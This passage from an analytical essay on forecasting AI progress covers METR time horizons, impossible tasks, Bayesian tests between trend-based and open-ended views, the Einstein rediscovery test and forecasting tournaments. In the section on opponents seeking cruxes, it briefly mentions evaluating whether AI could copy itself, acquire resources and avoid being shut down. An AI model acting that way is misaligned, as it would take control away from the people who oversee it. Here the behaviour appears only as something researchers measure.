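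The third objection is that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing, whereas METR checks that its tasks are possible. A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 35 minutes on possible tasks. If 10% of its real tasks are impossible, it has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to about 13 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. The 50% horizon falls much less, to about three hours when 10% are impossible.

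On the same assumptions, impossible tasks could explain the whole 33-fold gap at OpenAI only if they made up about 18% of all tasks. The 46% success rate on longer tasks makes this unlikely. A 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours, so agents should complete more than 80% of possible tasks that take two to four hours. Even if 18% of the tasks of that length were impossible, agents would complete at least 65% of them overall. Impossible tasks may be more common among long ones, but they probably explain only part of the gap. The rest suggests that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks imply.

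Naam's figures and METR's can both be right, because agents don't need to be reliable to save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes. If the researcher always tries the agent first and does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is 15 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 112 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as working alone. If checking takes an hour, using the agent is only 1.15 times as fast, and if checking takes more than about 83 minutes, it is slower than working alone. Agents therefore help most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making a script run faster.

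Low reliability is a bigger obstacle to SAR, because a company that relied on AI alone would have no human researchers to catch the failures. Agents might learn to check one another's work, which would bring SAR considerably closer. If they don't, the 80% horizon on real tasks would have to grow much faster than OpenAI's did between June and October for SAR to arrive in 2027.

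## Observations that would tell the two positions apart

When AI does better than a trend predicted, both sides can count the result as support. METR's time horizon, for example, now doubles about every 3.6 months instead of every seven. Someone who thinks progress is predictable can call this the same trend with a steeper slope, and someone who thinks it is open-ended can reply that nobody foresaw the change. An observation separates the two positions only if people on each side assigned it different probabilities beforehand.

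### How much one result is worth

Suppose a trend model gives an 80% chance that next year's best score will fall inside a stated range. The open-ended view, which leaves more room for surprises, gives 40%. If the score falls inside the range, the odds in favour of the trend model double, because 80% is twice 40%. If it falls outside, the odds drop to a third of what they were, because the trend model gave this outcome 20% and the open-ended view gave it 60%. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three hits and one miss ends up at

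2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 8/3

or 8 to 3 in favour of the trend, a probability of about 73%.

If the trend model is right, a typical result multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.4, so it would take about nine independent results to move from even odds to 20 to 1. At one test a year, that is about nine years, which is longer than many forecasters expect AGI to take.

Testing several measures in the same year helps only if the results are independent. If all three hits had a single cause, such as one training method that raised scores in coding, mathematics and computer use together, they would count for little more than one hit. One hit with one miss gives 2/3, or 3 to 2 against the trend. The same four results can therefore favour either side, depending on how closely they are related.

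Vague forecasts also do little to distinguish the two positions. A prediction that the time horizon will be between 10 and 10,000 hours next year would probably come true on either view. If its probability is 98% under the trend model and 95% under the open-ended view, a correct prediction multiplies the odds in favor of the trend model by only 1.03.

Two people who see the same results can also disagree because they started with different odds. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that time horizons are growing faster, that AI has proved famous theorems and that superforecasters underestimated it. He still doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, partly because such extraordinary events are rare. A person who began at 20 to 1 against the trend would still be at 7.5 to 1 against it after three hits and a miss. Williams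 adds that the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. More evidence that AI is improving will therefore not answer them.

### Extrapolations registered in advance

The easiest test to run compares a mechanical extrapolation with expert judgment. At the start of each year, the organisers publish a measure, a rule for extending its past values and an 80% range, and experts give their own ranges. The organisers have to fix the rule in advance because the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate, and they could otherwise pick a rate that fits the result. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every seven months would bring the best model to about 130 hours a year later, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 400.

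People who trust trends should expect about 80% of results to fall inside the ranges, and experts to do little better than the rule. Frequent misses would count against their view. Misses in both directions would be stronger evidence against it, since a run of misses in one direction might only mean that the slope had changed once. If progress is open-ended, the experts should miss often too. If the experts instead beat the rule year after year, that would count against both positions, because progress would be predictable, but only to people who know what companies are about to try.

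Past contests give a mixed picture. Extrapolation was competitive with human judgment over a wide range of questions but would have missed the jump in MATH scores. A fair contest should compare extrapolation with the judgment of both superforecasters and domain experts, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute, Metaculus or Epoch AI could run one with their existing tools. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would rule out AI companies as organisers.

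### The next change of method

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 could have been a good test of whether a trend continues after a change of method, but nobody had said beforehand how large a change in slope would count as a break. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, a factor of 1.9. This would have counted as a break, supporting the open-ended view, if the two sides had agreed on a threshold of 1.5, but not if they had agreed on 2.

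The two sides could agree now on a threshold for the next change. A likely candidate is a model that keeps learning after training, an ability that both Hassabis and Genewein and colleagues consider missing. A trend forecaster might predict that the index will rise by 7 to 30 points a year, roughly half to twice its recent rate, in the two years after such a model appears. A stall, or a jump worth several years of progress, would count against that forecast. Sutskever thinks that a system that learns as people do would be different in kind, so he should expect a result outside that range. If models gained this ability and scores stayed on the old trend, that would suggest that new methods help keep the trend going.

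Epoch AI could run this test by comparing models with and without the new method, as it did for reasoning. Deciding what counts as a change of method would be difficult, because several new techniques arrived together in 2024. An outside panel could decide this before anyone calculates the slopes. Even then the test would produce few results, since large changes of method seem to come years apart.

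### Slower growth in computing

Spending on AI hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for much longer. When its growth slows, people who predict AI progress from effective compute should be able to say in advance how much progress will slow. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, effective compute would grow at 62% of its old pace on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon follows effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5.8. If the gains from algorithms come entirely from using them at larger scale, progress would slow as much as compute does, to 31% of its old pace, and the doubling time would be almost a year.

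Someone who thinks progress depends on ideas has no reason to expect either figure, because the next decisive idea could arrive in a year of flat spending. If abilities kept growing at the old rate long after growth in compute slowed, that would count against explaining progress by compute. But Kokotajlo would also expect this if AI had taken over much of the research, so somebody would have to measure AI's share of the work too. A plateau that began while compute was still growing fast would be easier to interpret and would count heavily against the trend.

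Nobody can run this experiment on the whole industry. Epoch AI could instead compare companies whose compute grows at different rates, or study the effects of a chip shortage. But companies copy each other's methods, so a company with few chips might keep up by using ideas that its rivals needed many chips to develop. The comparison would then understate the importance of compute.

### From checkable work to judgment

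If benchmark scores track general ability (claim 4), gains in coding and mathematics should carry over, perhaps with a delay, to work that a program cannot grade. This can be measured by comparing the odds of success. A model that goes from 50% to 90% on tasks a program can grade has multiplied its odds by nine, and the same multiple would take it from 10% to 50% on tasks that require judgment. A rise from 10% to only 15% would multiply its odds by about 1.6, which would fit Lambert's view that models can become superb engineers without becoming generally superintelligent.

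Historians have begun to provide evidence from a field where answers can't be checked automatically. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, thinks the models of September 2026 could help historians make many advances, which he says wasn't true a year earlier. But he expects them to do best on problems experts have already identified, and above all on those where someone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Two months later, Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reported that OpenAI's newest model could research an open historical problem from start to finish and form its own hypotheses.

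This is some evidence that ability carries over, but historians who try new models are likely to choose problems that suit the models and to write about the successes. In a fairer test, a panel of historians would choose the problems before anyone ran a model. The set would include questions of interpretation that no document can settle, and specialists would grade answers from models and colleagues without knowing which were which. METR could do the same for AI research, where it already has models design evaluations. Either test would need graders who mostly agree with one another, because otherwise a rising score might only show that models had learned what graders like.

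### Rediscovering Einstein's physics

Hassabis proposed a test of original discovery in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his suggestion to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A later account, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), sets the cutoff at 1901 and requires the system to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein relied on measurements of that effect that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, so a strict 1901 cutoff would give the system less evidence than Einstein had.

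One of Hassabis's colleagues at Google DeepMind predicts that language models will fail such tests. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, and induction, which infers a rule from many cases, from *abduction*, which proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. He must therefore have used abduction, and Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of it. A language model that passed the test would prove Zahavy wrong. A system that also learned from realistic simulations of the physical world might pass without proving him wrong, because he thinks such simulations could supply what language models lack.

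*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the case of Max Planck, who had to propose a physical possibility that classical theory did not contain. It argues that abduction starts when keeping a theory's existing rules becomes untenable. If that is right, a model may also need something that makes it abandon rules that have worked well.

People who think today's methods are enough should expect answers to get steadily closer to the correct ones as researchers train larger models on old text. If much larger models got no closer, that would count against their view.

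The first attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it a description of the photoelectric effect and the elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, close to the idea of light quanta. Usually, though, it imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

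These failures are only weak evidence about today's best models, because the historical models are much less capable. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The models that produced the proofs of 2026 are far stronger, and there may not be enough old text to train a historical model to their level with current methods. Einstein managed with much less reading, so the test partly measures how efficiently a system learns, and Sutskever thinks today's models learn inefficiently.

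Information from after a model's cutoff date also leaks into its training data, often through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If a historical model produced relativity, the theory might therefore have been in its training data.

Researchers could instead take a modern model and disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in 48%, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced every name and symbol. It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the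 formula from its algebra. Disguise therefore fails for one of the discoveries in Hassabis's test.

AI systems cannot have memorised the physics of a world that researchers have just invented. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving them artificial worlds with hidden laws, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides discovery into four steps, so that a model can fail one and pass the others. In a similar experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. Mullainathan's colleague Vafa stresses in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that they are asking whether AI has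 yet gone from making predictions to understanding the world, not whether it ever can.

Real discoveries are another kind of evidence, and the AI can't have seen the answers beforehand because nobody knew them. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mullainathan considers this a true conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Critics could say the latter of almost any discovery, including special relativity, which uses equations that Lorentz had already found. Failure to make a new discovery is ambiguous too, because, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out, there may be no simple, testable theory as important as special relativity left to find.

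### Opponents who looked for tests together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Whether progress is predictable is a different question, but the project is a rare record of opponents searching systematically for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because policymakers and the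 public had started paying more attention to the risk.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, which are questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. The project scored each question by how much the answer should change one person's belief and by how much it should change the gap between two people. One worried participant's forecast of 25%, for example, might fall to 6.2% if the answer was yes and rise to 29.7% if it was no. With a 20% chance of yes, the average stays at 25%:

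0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that a question like this is only 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, a gap that a few years of benchmark scores can do little to close.

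The worried participants would learn most from research on making AI safe, and the sceptics from demonstrations that AI seeks power or from new lethal technologies. Each group would also learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Following peers is reasonable if they have noticed something new, but people who wait for one another may all react late.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and used their answers to write 75 questions about AI risk. Using forecasts from eight superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the questions due in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The institute has put some of the 75 questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them.

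Opponents in the dispute over AGI itself tried something similar in July 2025, when people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* met at a two-day workshop to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk later that year, sets out what they agreed on. They thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also thought that "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029.

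Much of the evidence due in the next few years would not move either side. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, so perfect benchmark scores would not change their minds. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

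The two sides couldn't find a near-term disagreement in 2025, but they may have one now. In the joint statement, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If no such slowdown occurs and companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027, that will count against the project's model. If companies no longer need them by then, Narayanan and Kapoor's position will be harder to defend.

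### Changing the measure afterwards

Any of these tests can fail if one side redefines AGI after seeing the result. The joint statement predicts that in early 2029 AI will not be able to "independently discover new science". The mathematics of 2026 may already have proved that wrong, depending on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they could reject any demonstration done only in a laboratory. On the other side, Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived. Many people would expect an AGI to be able to build a company like Nvidia, but according to 程, Huang soon added that thousands of AI agents had no chance of doing so by themselves.

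Trend forecasters can also change the measure. When models approach the top score on a benchmark, forecasters switch to a harder one and continue the trend line. They often have good reasons, but a forecaster who can fit any result to the theory is in effect giving every result the same probability as the opposing view does, so no amount of evidence can change the odds between the two positions.

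Agreeing on the measure, the deadline and the judge in advance would prevent most of this. If testers have to replace a measure, they can score the same models on both versions, so that forecasters can convert their predictions to the new scale before newer models come out. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for planners to stop assuming that AGI is far off, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The second trigger is still open to argument, because "half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, the tasks or the cost. The LEAP panel's vote in 2030 will at least produce a clear answer, though the panellists' idea of rapid progress may have changed by then.
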